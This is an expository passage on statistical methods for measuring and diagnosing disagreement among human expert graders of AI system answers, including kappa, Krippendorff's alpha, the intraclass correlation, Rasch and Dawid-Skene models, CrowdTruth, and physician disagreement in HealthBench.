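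A handful of repeats is too few to show whether a grader is consistent. A grader who changes their mark on 20% of repeats has an 11% chance of changing none out of ten, but only a 1% chance of changing none out of 20. The repeats should be mixed with new answers in a later session, and they shouldn't include the most memorable answers, because an expert who remembers an answer may also remember the mark. The guidance must stay the same between sessions, or a grader who correctly follows a revised version will look inconsistent.

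### Written reasons and a box for unclear guidance

Marks show where graders differ but little of their reasoning. Patwardhan and colleagues had their experts justify every ranking in detail, then sorted the justifications to find out why each AI system lost to the human professional. Some justifications were too unclear to sort. A form with specific fields may prevent that. The fields could cover the criterion that decided the mark, the words in the answer that mattered most, and a one-sentence explanation.

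Graders should write down their reasons for every answer as they mark it, before they know which marks a colleague will dispute. If they write their reasons after learning of a dispute, they are partly defending the mark they gave.

The form should also have a box to tick when the guidance is unclear, with space for the reading that the grader adopted. One of the gardeners might tick it and write, "I took 'hold off for a week or two' to mean letting the soil dry out." If three graders give the same mark but two tick the box, they may have chosen the same reading by luck, and the next three graders may not. If the marks differ and nobody ticks the box, either somebody made a mistake or the graders read a sentence differently and each thought it was clear.

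Giving graders a separate box to report problems with the question helps to distinguish faults in the question from faults in the guidance. Patwardhan and colleagues had graders rate how well each of 220 tasks was specified. The graders considered 89% well specified, 8% underspecified and 3% overspecified. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen treat difficulty in grading answers as a sign that the guidance needs updating.

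### Pairwise agreement and chance

*Pairwise agreement* is the easiest measure to understand. It is the share of pairs of graders who gave an answer the same mark. If three graders mark an answer pass, pass and fail, one of the three pairs agrees, so pairwise agreement on that answer is 33%. Testers then average over all the answers. With two graders, this average is the same as percent agreement, which McHugh (2012) describes in *Interrater reliability* as the traditional measure.

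Pairwise agreement differs from the share of answers on which all graders agree. If three graders mark answers pass or fail and pairwise agreement is 80%, all three agree on only 70% of the answers.

When marks have a middle value, testers can count partial agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the AI system as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then calculated agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. If one grader marks a win and the other a tie, that counts as half an agreement. Their reported 71% agreement between experts is an average of these values.

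A serious weakness of pairwise agreement is that some of it happens by chance. Hallgren gives the example of two people who label patients as depressed or not depressed without looking at them. If each labels half the patients as depressed, they will agree 50% of the time. If each labels 10% as depressed, they will agree 82% of the time, because two people who nearly always say "not depressed" will usually agree.

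*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The rate of chance agreement, $p_e$, is the product of the two graders' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates.

Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers and agree on 90. If each passes 50 answers, chance agreement is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.50$, and kappa is $(0.90-0.50)/0.50=0.80$. If each passes 90 answers, chance agreement is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, and kappa is $(0.90-0.82)/0.18=0.44$.

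| | Each passes 50 | Each passes 90 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both pass | 45 | 85 |
| Both fail | 45 | 5 |
| Only one passes | 10 | 10 |
| Pairwise agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | .80 | .44 |

Statisticians disagree about whether the .44 is fair. Hallgren calls this the prevalence problem and considers such values unrepresentatively low. One adjusted version of kappa, which corrects for prevalence, gives .80 in both cases. Gwet's AC1, the measure used in the study of stigma, estimates chance agreement differently and gives .80 in the first case and .88 in the second. The same 100 answers can therefore give agreement values of .44, .80 or .88. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers could pick whichever coefficient makes their work look best.

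The best measure of agreement depends on what the marks are for. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers and each fails ten, but only five answers are failed by both. This disagreement, which kappa reflects, is a real concern for a tester who wants to find the bad answers. It matters less if the tester only wants to know what share of the answers pass, because both graders put that share at 90%.

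Kappa can fall as an AI system improves, even if the graders, the guidance and the rate of agreement stay the same. If one version gets half its answers right and the next gets 90% right, kappa can drop from .80 to .44. Testers should therefore publish the full table of marks with the coefficient.

The table also shows the direction of the disagreements, which kappa does not. Suppose two graders agree on 80 of 100 answers, passing 50 and failing 30. If each grader passes 10 of the 20 disputed answers, kappa is .58. If one grader passes all 20 and the other none, kappa is .60. Kappa is nearly the same in both cases, although only the second looks like a difference in severity.

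### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa in its original form is for two graders who sort the same answers into categories. *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of graders, and it can cope with missing marks. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. To calculate $D_e$ for pass-or-fail marks, put all the marks in one pile, whoever gave them, and work out how often two marks drawn at random would differ. When two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers, the pile holds 180 passes and 20 fails, and two random marks differ 18.1% of the time. The graders actually differ on 10% of the answers, so alpha is $1-0.10/0.181$, or .45, almost the same as kappa.

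Alpha can also take account of how far apart two marks are. For example, two graders might mark 100 answers correct, partially correct or incorrect, agreeing on 30 answers of each kind and disagreeing on the other ten. Those ten disagreements could all be between correct and partially correct, or all between correct and incorrect. Treating the marks as unrelated categories gives an alpha of .85 in both cases. Scoring them 2, 1 and 0 and using the squared distance between them gives .92 in the first case and .72 in the second. An ordinal version of alpha uses only the order of the marks and how common each one is, so it doesn't assume that the steps between marks are equal.

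This is why Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer alpha to plain accuracy for their three grades. Their sample prompt for an autograder adds a fourth grade for refusals, which doesn't belong on a scale from incorrect to correct. Testers who use the ordinal version of alpha should analyse refusals separately. Patwardhan and colleagues decided against both kappa and alpha because their scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 are ordered. That is a fair objection to the basic form of kappa, but alpha has a version for ordered scores.

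Correcting for chance can change which marks look reliable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, two people's ratings on a five-point scale were within one point of each other 84% of the time for form and 82% for meaning. But alpha, which corrects for chance, was .61 for form and .33 for meaning. One likely reason is that the ratings for meaning covered less of the scale, so two ratings were more likely to be within a point of each other by chance.

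### The intraclass correlation

When graders give numerical scores, such as 0 to 10, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}+\sigma^2_{\text{graders}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{graders}}$ is the variance due to differences in how severely graders mark. The last term combines random slips with each grader's views of particular answers. Separating them requires the same grader to grade the same answer more than once.

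The intraclass correlation has many versions, and two choices affect the result most. One is whether to count differences in graders' severity as error. If one grader gives five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and another gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, they rank the answers identically. The *consistency* version, which leaves out $\sigma^2_{\text{graders}}$, is therefore 1, while the *agreement* version, which includes it, is .56. Ten Hove and colleagues recommend the agreement version when a score has to meet a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, and the consistency version when only the order of the answers matters. Calculating both helps trace disagreement, because a large gap between them is a sign that the graders differ in severity.

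The other choice is whether to report the reliability of one grader's score or of the average of several. If one grader's score has a reliability of .50, the average of three has a reliability of .75. Reporting .75 is correct if the final marks are averages of three, but misleading if three experts graded a small subset and one expert graded everything else.

Like kappa, the intraclass correlation drops when the answers are too similar. Hallgren imagines two studies in which the same people rate therapists' empathy from 1 to 5. Reliability is good in a clinic with varied therapists. Among highly trained therapists, nearly all the ratings are 4 or 5 and reliability is low, even though the raters are no worse. The same could easily happen with AI answers. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated medical reports without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them.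 At least half of the 100 ratings of the reports' reliability were 4. With so little variation between reports, even small differences between physicians would produce a low intraclass correlation.

| Measure | Marks | Number of graders | Works if graders overlap only partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | Any | Two or more | Yes |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, or ordered marks in its weighted form | Two, or an average over pairs | Only on answers that both graded |
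| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered marks or numbers | Two or more | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation | Numbers | Two or more, preferably three | Yes, in versions for incomplete designs |

Ordinal alpha is usually the best single coefficient when a rotating group of experts gives marks such as correct, partially correct and incorrect. Pairwise agreement should appear beside alpha because readers can easily understand it.

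### What counts as good agreement

Several statisticians have proposed bands for interpreting these coefficients. Hallgren lists the three best-known sets, by Landis and Koch, by Krippendorff and by Cicchetti.

| Proposed by | Usually applied to | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch (1977) | Kappa | Up to .20 slight, .21 to .40 fair, .41 to .60 moderate, .61 to .80 substantial, above .80 almost perfect |
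| Krippendorff (1980) | Alpha | Below .67 too low to rely on, .67 to .80 tentative conclusions, above .80 firm conclusions |
| Cicchetti (1994) | Intraclass correlation | Below .40 poor, .40 to .59 fair, .60 to .74 good, .75 and above excellent |

The UK institute's alpha usually falls between .75 and .90. An alpha of .75 is excellent by Cicchetti's bands and substantial by Landis and Koch's, but Krippendorff would allow only tentative conclusions from it. The .44 in the example above is moderate by Landis and Koch's bands but too low to use by Krippendorff's thresholds. The institute's range describes finished question sets, so it isn't a fair standard for a first attempt.

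These cut-offs are conventions. No experiment showed that marks become trustworthy at .80. Krippendorff based his bands on his own work analysing texts and accepted that other purposes might need different ones. A cut-off of .80 may be too low if a wrong mark could lead a government to misjudge a dangerous capability, but .60 may be enough if testers only want to know which of two very different systems is better.

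A single cut-off also doesn't account for uncertainty in the estimate. If each grader passes half of 100 answers, a kappa of .80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .68 to .92. If each passes 90, a kappa of .44 has an interval of about .16 to .73. With only 50 answers and the same kappa and pass rate, the interval would be about .04 to .85, nearly the whole range from chance to almost perfect agreement. A useful estimate requires either more answers or a sample with more bad ones. Testers who add bad answers should report this, because kappa will no longer describe agreement on the system's ordinary output.

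A low agreement value can have several causes, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) and Hallgren's tutorial both note, and the value alone doesn't identify which one applies. For example, the alpha for the Thai bar examiners' marks supports two explanations. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues left out one of the three examiners, alpha for the 15 shared answers rose to .76, which on its own might have led someone to retrain that examiner. When the researchers kept all three examiners and left out the three contested answers instead, alpha rose to .73. Someone who saw only this second result would have reread those answers and found the gap in the regulation.

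## Locating the disagreement in the guidance, the answers or the graders

Two panels of graders can have the same level of agreement for very different reasons. Suppose that four graders, A to D, mark the same ten answers pass (P) or fail (F). In one panel, A and B pass three answers that C and D fail:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
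| A | P | P | P | F | P | P | F | P | P | F | 7 |
| B | P | P | P | F | P | P | F | P | P | F | 7 |
| C | P | P | F | F | P | F | F | P | F | F | 4 |
| D | P | P | F | F | P | F | F | P | F | F | 4 |

In the other panel, A, B and C give identical marks and D differs from them on four answers:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
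| A | P | P | F | P | F | P | F | P | F | P | 6 |
| B | P | P | F | P | F | P | F | P | F | P | 6 |
| C | P | P | F | P | F | P | F | P | F | P | 6 |
| D | P | F | P | P | F | F | F | P | P | P | 6 |

Four graders form six pairs, so ten answers give 60 comparisons. In one case, the graders split two against two on three answers, and four of the six pairs disagree on each. In the other, they split three against one on four answers, and three of the six pairs disagree on each. Both cases have 12 disagreements, so pairwise agreement is 80% in both.

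To tell the panels apart, testers can work out how often each grader agrees with the others, then leave out one grader at a time and recalculate.

| | Two camps | One outlier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pairwise agreement, all four graders | 80% | 80% |
| How often A agrees with the others | 80% | 87% |
| How often D agrees with the others | 80% | 60% |
| Pairwise agreement without A | 80% | 73% |
| Pairwise agreement without D | 80% | 100% |

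In the outlier panel, all the disagreement involves D. In the two-camp panel, each grader agrees with the others 80% of the time on average, and leaving out any one grader doesn't change the panel's average. These averages don't show the camps, so testers also need the agreement rate for each pair. A agrees with B on every answer, but with C and D on only 70%.

Carelessness doesn't easily explain steady camps, because two careless people would seldom err in the same direction on the same answers. It is more likely that the guidance can be read in two ways. If answers 3, 6 and 9 all advise the plant's owner to "hold off for a week or two", A and B may count that as letting the soil dry out while C and D don't. Or the camps may belong to two schools of thought that would disagree however clear the guidance was. The marks alone can't show which explanation is right, so it helps to check whether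 the disputed answers all depend on the same phrase in the guidance, and whether the camps match the graders' training.

D's marks also have more than one possible explanation. D may be careless, may have misread the guidance, or may be right. If answers 2 and 6 recommend a harmful dose of fertiliser, and answers 3 and 9 describe a valid treatment that the guidance doesn't mention, then D is the best expert on the panel. Dropping D to reach 100% agreement would then leave testers with three graders who make the same mistakes.

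Leaving out answers is less informative than leaving out graders, because removing the disputed answers always raises agreement to 100%, as it does in both panels. The useful check is whether the removed answers have something in common, as the three contested answers in the Thai bar examination did.

### Splitting a mark into parts

Comparing pairs becomes unwieldy in larger projects. Twelve graders form 66 pairs, and each pair may agree on some criteria and not on others. *Generalizability theory*, a statistical method that psychologists developed for tests, handles this by treating each mark as a sum:

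$$\text{mark}=\text{average}+\text{answer}+\text{grader}+\text{rest}.$$

With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, A's mark for answer 3 in the two-camp panel is 1. The average of all 40 marks is 0.55. Half the graders passed answer 3, which is 0.05 below the average, and A passes 70% of answers, which is 0.15 above it. Adjusting the average for both differences gives 0.65, which leaves 0.35 of A's mark unexplained.

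Doing this for every mark shows how much of the disagreement comes from severity. The variance of the marks within an answer, averaged over the ten answers, is 0.075 in both panels. In the two-camp panel, 0.0225 of this comes from differences in severity and the other 0.0525 does not. In the outlier panel, none of it comes from severity, because D passes six answers, the same number as each of the other graders.

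The leftover disagreement is therefore worth examining grader by grader. In the outlier panel, D accounts for 75% of the sum of squared leftovers, and leftovers that large point to a grader who differs from the rest of the panel. In the two-camp panel, each grader accounts for 25%, but A's leftovers are identical to B's and the exact opposite of C's and D's. Leftovers that rise and fall together in this way point to a camp.

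Most guidance has several criteria, which adds more parts:

$$\text{mark}=\text{average}+a+c+g+ac+ag+cg+\text{rest}.$$

Here $a$, $c$ and $g$ stand for the answer, the criterion and the grader, and $ac$, $ag$ and $cg$ for their interactions. For example, $cg$ is how much more harshly or leniently a grader marks one criterion than the grader's general severity would predict. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* divides essay scores into the same seven parts, with candidates, tasks and raters in place of answers, criteria and graders.

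Three of the seven cause no disagreement. If an answer is good, if a criterion is hard to meet, or if an answer does badly on one criterion in particular, that affects every grader's marks equally. Only the four parts that involve the grader can make marks differ:

| Part | Example | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Ben marks lower than the others throughout | Severity |
| Criterion × grader | Ben marks lower only on the advice about soil | An unclear criterion, or a different professional standard |
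| Answer × grader | Ben marks one reply lower on every criterion | A reaction to that reply, for example to its tone |
| Rest | Ben fails one reply on one criterion | Case-specific disagreement, or a slip |

Disagreement caused by an unclear criterion shows up in the criterion × grader part only if each grader sticks to one interpretation across answers. If graders' interpretations change from one answer to the next, the disagreement shows up in the remaining part instead. Testers should therefore also check whether that part is larger for some criteria than for others.

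In *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, senior doctors rated trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons on various tasks. Real differences between the trainees explained 26.9% of the variance in the ratings. Differences in the raters' severity explained 10.8%, their reactions to particular trainees 10.4%, and their differing standards for particular tasks 3.1%. Clearer standards for each task would therefore have removed little of the disagreement that the study could trace to a source. However, 40.1% of the variance was residual, which can include disagreement about specific cases.

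The proportions can be very different in other tests. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* analyses scores from a test for managerial jobs, in which differences between candidates accounted for 53.2% of the variance and differences in raters' severity for only 3.2%. Testers therefore have to estimate the proportions for their own test.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

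Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) gave some of these parts more familiar names. By noise they mean unwanted variation between judgments that should be identical. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, explain the terms with examples from radiotherapy. If one doctor always outlines larger target areas than a colleague, that is *level noise*. If doctors differ in how they respond to particular kinds of tumour, that is *pattern noise*. *Occasion noise* comes from passing influences such as tiredness or lack of time, and it forms part of pattern noise. The total is called system noise:

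$$\text{system noise}^2=\text{level noise}^2+\text{pattern noise}^2.$$

System noise squared is 0.075 in both example panels. Level noise makes up 30% of that in the two-camp panel and none of it in the outlier panel.

Level noise corresponds to the grader part of a mark, and pattern noise to the other three parts that involve the grader. Hidden repeats measure occasion noise. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) attributed 2.4% of the variance in physicians' marks to level noise, but they couldn't separate stable patterns from occasion noise because no physician had graded the same case twice.

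The word "noise" fits some disagreements better than others. If A and B belong to one respectable school of gardening and C and D to another, the variation between them counts as pattern noise in this calculation, but it isn't necessarily unwanted.

Pattern noise is also easy to measure badly. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, had several people label the same items used to test AI systems. They calculated level noise as the standard deviation of the labellers' averages, which would be 0.15 in the two-camp panel and 0 in the outlier panel. One simple measure of pattern noise is the standard deviation of the items' averages, but Kejriwal and colleagues point out that this can be above zero even when all the labellers agree. If they all call the same 60 sentences plausible and the same 40 implausible, the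 measure is 0.49, although there is no noise.

Their replacement takes the standard deviation of the labels within each item, then the standard deviation of those figures across items. It is correctly zero when everyone agrees, but it is also zero when the labellers split evenly on every item, because the spread is then the same for every item. The average variance within an item, used for the 0.075 above, avoids both problems.

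### Estimating each grader's severity

Generalizability theory is mainly a way to find out how much severity matters overall. The *many-facet Rasch model* is designed to estimate each grader's own severity. For pass-or-fail marks, it can be written as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta-\delta-\rho,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a pass, $\theta$ is the quality of the answer, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the criterion and $\rho$ is the severity of the grader. All three are on the same scale, in units called logits.

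If an answer has a quality of 1 and the criterion has a difficulty of 0, a grader with a severity of 0 will pass it 73% of the time and a grader with a severity of 1 will pass it 50% of the time. For an excellent answer with a quality of 4, the figures are 98% and 95%. Severity therefore lowers the pass rate much more for borderline answers than for excellent ones, whereas in the simple sum used above it changes every mark by the same amount.

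With more than two possible marks, the equation gives the odds of each mark against the one below it, and a further term sets the threshold for each step. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) lets these thresholds differ between raters, which separates harsh raters from those who avoid the ends of the scale.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models, and 15 trained raters scored them from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Where at least two people had rated the same summary, agreement was poor to moderate, with a weighted kappa between .31 and .50. By the model's estimates, raters 2, 6 and 8 were lenient and raters 4, 10 and 12 were relatively severe. Rater 10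 also kept to the middle of the scale for many of the sources, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that this rater's work needs a closer look.

Rater 10 may not be at fault. Most of the other raters seldom used the lower scores and gave many summaries a 7, especially for accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that either the summaries were good or the raters couldn't tell the levels apart. If it was the latter, rater 10 may have been one of the few who could tell them apart. The guidance may also have contributed. For three of the four criteria, it described only scores of 1, 4 and 7, so each rater had to decide what a 6 meant.

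Allowing for graders' severity changed the ranking of the language models, but the evidence for the new ranking is limited. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the statistical model separately for each source of summaries because they couldn't estimate one model for all the sources together. As a result, many of the severity figures rest on few ratings, and the separate scales may not be comparable. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a proof of concept.

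One severity figure per grader can also hide useful information about how that grader's severity varies by criterion. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments with a ten-item questionnaire on hate speech, and compared them with human raters. They added a term for each pairing of language model and item, which is the criterion × grader part of a mark. Thirty of these 90 terms were statistically significant.

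All nine models were more likely to label a comment as hate speech overall than their other ratings would suggest, and generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol read the comments with the largest differences and found that the models seemed to interpret the severe items more literally than people did and to apply the overall label more broadly. These item-level differences give testers specific wording to examine, which an average severity would not.

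The same study found a fault in the guidance that the agreement figures did not show. For the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds between the five possible responses were out of order. In a Rasch model, this means that at least one middle response is never the most likely choice, however mild or extreme the comment. Yet the models agreed well on the violence item, with an alpha of .758. Sachdeva and Boudol would merge some of the responses, a change that a tester who looked only at alpha would not have made.

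Severity can depend on the order of the items in the guidance. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten items, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly less likely to give the more hateful ratings. These were language models, but randomising the order of the criteria would be an easy way to check for the same effect in people.

### The UK institute's framework

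Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *SKEWED SCORE*, describe the UK AI Security Institute's statistical framework for checking autograders, which handles human graders in the same way. Like the Rasch model, it assumes that each mark reflects a position on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly. In the version most useful for tracing disagreement, that position is

$$\text{average}+\text{grader}+\text{AI system}+\text{question}+(\text{grader}\times\text{question}).$$

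Dubois and colleagues give the example of an invented researcher, Florence, who has two AI systems answer four questions 25 times each. Every grader marks all 200 answers on a scale from 1 to 10. In the simulated results, alpha is below zero. The fitted model shows that the human graders consistently give higher marks than the autograders, with little sign that particular graders treat particular questions differently.

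Florence then uses the model to simulate the marks graders would give if they were all equally severe. Alpha rises substantially, which shows that the low figure came mostly from steady differences in severity rather than random inconsistency. This test is more direct than comparing the consistency and agreement versions of the intraclass correlation, and it also gives a range of uncertainty for alpha.

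All the data in the paper are simulated, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how real experts behave. Florence can estimate a separate grader × question term because each grader marks 50 answers to each question. This term will reveal when the two camps disagree about every answer to one badly written question, but probably not when their disputed answers are scattered over many questions. To detect that, testers would need a term for each criterion as well.

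### An error table for each grader

A grader who is neither strict nor lenient can still make many mistakes. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a way to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the correct answers, originally for compiling patients' medical records. For grading, the method produces a table for each grader, showing how often that grader gives each mark to answers that deserve a pass and to answers that deserve a fail.

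Since nobody knows which answers deserve which mark, the calculation has to estimate both at once:

1. Use the graders' votes to estimate how likely each answer is to deserve a pass.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate how often each grader passes good answers and bad ones.
3. Use the error rates to revise the probability for each answer, so that reliable graders count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

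For the outlier panel, the calculation ends with A, B and C making no errors. It estimates that six answers deserve a pass and four deserve a fail, and D's table is:

| | D passes | D fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers that deserve a pass | 4 | 2 |
| Answers that deserve a fail | 2 | 2 |

D passes 67% of the good answers and 50% of the bad ones, so D barely distinguishes between them. These pass rates are more informative than a severity of zero, but with only ten answers they are very uncertain.

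The method gives a misleading result for the two-camp panel. If the calculation starts from the graders' votes, its final estimate is that C and D make no errors and that A and B wrongly pass half of the bad answers. This happens because the graders unanimously passed four answers and unanimously failed three, which has nothing to do with the disputed answers. If they had unanimously passed three and failed four, the calculation would have favoured A and B instead.

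This happens because the data don't fit the model's assumptions. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that Dawid and Skene's model assumes each grader behaves the same way throughout, and that graders' errors are independent given the correct mark. Two graders who share a reading of the guidance make the same "errors" together, so their errors aren't independent. The model also assumes that there is a correct mark. If the camps represent two defensible schools of thought, the model will still classify one of them as wrong.

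*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when several annotators label the same items and seem to have different biases. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which allows for difficult items. The probability that a grader gives the correct mark becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the grader's ability and $\beta$ is how easy the answer is to mark. A grader with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an answer with an ease of 1, but only 55% of the time when the ease is 0.1. Good graders who disagree about a hard answer therefore lose less credit than they would for disagreeing about an easy one. GLAD still assumes one correct mark, so it doesn't solve the problem of two schools.

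### Scoring graders, answers and criteria together

CrowdTruth is a set of measures for work by online crowds that doesn't begin by looking for one correct mark. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that poor work shouldn't be mistaken for ambiguity in the material, or the reverse. It calculates a score from 0 to 1 for each worker, each item and each label that a worker can apply. In expert grading, these could be the graders, the answers and the criteria that a grader ticks as met.

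Each score depends on the others. An answer's score, which measures how clear it is, is the average agreement between pairs of graders, weighted by the graders' own scores:

$$\text{clarity}=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}q_i\,q_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i\neq j}q_i\,q_j}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the score of grader $i$, and $s_{ij}$ measures how similar the marks of graders $i$ and $j$ are. With a single pass-or-fail mark, $s_{ij}$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A grader's score is their agreement with each colleague separately, multiplied by their agreement with the colleagues' combined marks. Disagreements over unclear answers count for less. All the scores start at 1, and the calculation repeats until they settle.

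In the outlier panel, A, B and C each score 0.83 after the first round and D scores 0.36. The clarity of the four disputed answers rises from 0.50 to 0.70 in the next round because D's marks carry less weight. In the two-camp panel, all four graders score 0.67 after the first round, and the clarity of the disputed answers stays at about 0.33. CrowdTruth therefore attributes most of the disagreement to D in the outlier panel and to the answers in the two-camp panel, without choosing between the camps.

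A low clarity score doesn't show whether the answer or the guidance is ambiguous. To find out, testers need the scores for the criteria. If graders disagree about the soil criterion on many answers, its score will be low, and its wording is the first thing to check. If graders usually agree on the criterion but one answer has a low score, the problem is more likely to be in that answer.

Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that the agreement between individual workers can identify "communities of thought", which would include camps like these. But their score averages each worker's agreement with everybody else. In the two-camp panel that average is 0.80 for all four graders, so testers have to look at the agreement between each pair to find the camps.

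### Erratic graders

Pass rates are misleading in the example panels, though testers often compare them first because they are easy to calculate. C and D look strict, although the most likely explanation of their marks is an unclear criterion. In the outlier panel, D looks normal because two undeserved fails cancel two undeserved passes. The basic Rasch model has the same weakness, because it gives equal severities to graders with equal totals when everyone grades the same answers.

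To find erratic graders, testers have to measure inconsistency separately from strictness. In *How Raters Differ*, Sollerman did this with six experienced mathematics teachers who assessed 74 students' spoken work in three formats. The teachers used shared guidance but had no joint training session. In each format, one teacher was significantly stricter than the other in 11 or 12 of the 15 pairs of teachers. Six to nine pairs showed significant random inconsistency, which a comparison of average marks would miss.

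Severity also changed with the format. One teacher graded group discussions and paired conversations more leniently than all five colleagues did, but graded individual presentations significantly more strictly than four of the five. Averaging across the formats would have made this teacher's severity look fairly ordinary.

Asking graders how sure they are is unlikely to expose the problem. Sollerman's teachers were fairly or very certain of 85% to 92% of their judgments, depending on the format, but any two of them gave exactly the same total only 17% to 27% of the time.

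It would be more useful to give D the four disputed answers again without saying they are repeats. If D gives the same marks, D probably isn't guessing, since someone marking at random would repeat all four only 6% of the time. D's written reasons then become important. If D reverses two of the four, carelessness is a better explanation.

### Different answers and small samples

The example panels are easy to interpret because all four graders marked the same answers. In larger projects, graders usually don't all mark the same answers, and the models can't compensate for too little overlap. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that severity becomes hard to estimate when one group of raters scores material nobody else has scored.

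Pass rates can differ widely between batches by chance. Suppose six equally strict graders each mark 20 different answers, drawn at random from a pool in which 70% deserve a pass. On average, the highest and lowest pass rates will be about 26 percentage points apart. With 200 answers each, the gap would still average about eight points.

Some common rules for flagging graders take too little account of chance. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) mark crowd workers as spammers if their agreement scores fall more than one standard deviation from the average, then check a sample by hand. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one worker in six will be that far below the average even if all of them work equally well. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest a stricter cutoff, flagging the top and bottom 2.5% of raters on each measure,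 but in a large enough group this will always flag someone. Testers can use either rule to decide whose work to read first, but a flag alone is not a reason to remove an expert.

It is better to adjust each estimate for how much evidence supports it. Dubois and colleagues do this with *partial pooling*, which pulls each grader's estimate towards the group average, most strongly for graders who have marked few answers. Suppose graders' true pass rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and one grader passes only 50% of answers. If that figure comes from ten answers, partial pooling estimates that the grader's true pass rate is about two points below the average, instead of 20. If it comes from 200 answers, the estimate is about 14 points below, and the grader is probably strict.

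Testers can work out how often a pattern of lone dissenters or camps would arise by chance. If four equally good graders produce four lone dissents, the chance that all four come from the same person is 1 in 64, so the outlier panel is fairly strong evidence that D differs from the others. If D had made only three of the four, the evidence would be weak, because some grader would make at least three about 20% of the time.

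The evidence for the two camps is weaker than it looks. Four graders can split two against two in three ways, so three even splits would all fall along the same line 11% of the time by chance. With five even splits, this would happen about 1% of the time. Testers should therefore have the same four people grade more answers before they rewrite the guidance.

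## Where disagreement lay among physicians grading medical answers

OpenAI has released an unusually large set of expert marks with HealthBench, a medical test it published in 2025. Researchers can use these marks to look for the sources of disagreement in real grading. The test contains 5,000 conversations in which members of the public or health professionals ask an AI system for help. The conversations fall under seven themes (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, 2025). One theme, "context-seeking", tests whether the system notices that important details are missing and asks for them. Another, "hedging", tests whether it expresses the right amount of uncertainty. In one hedging example, a user demands a definite cause for a headache and refuses to give more details.

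Physicians decided whether each of the AI systems' answers met a given criterion, yes or no. There were 34 criteria. Under one, which Han and Kim (2026) reproduce in *Agreement Without Alignment*, an answer fails if it asks the user follow-up questions or states what further information would help.

Borgohain and Mariathas call each pairing of an answer with a criterion a *case*. In their data, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

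Pairs of physicians agreed about 78% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Because 77% of marks were passes, two marks drawn at random would differ only 35.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly $1-0.22/0.354$, or .38, which Krippendorff would consider too low to rely on.

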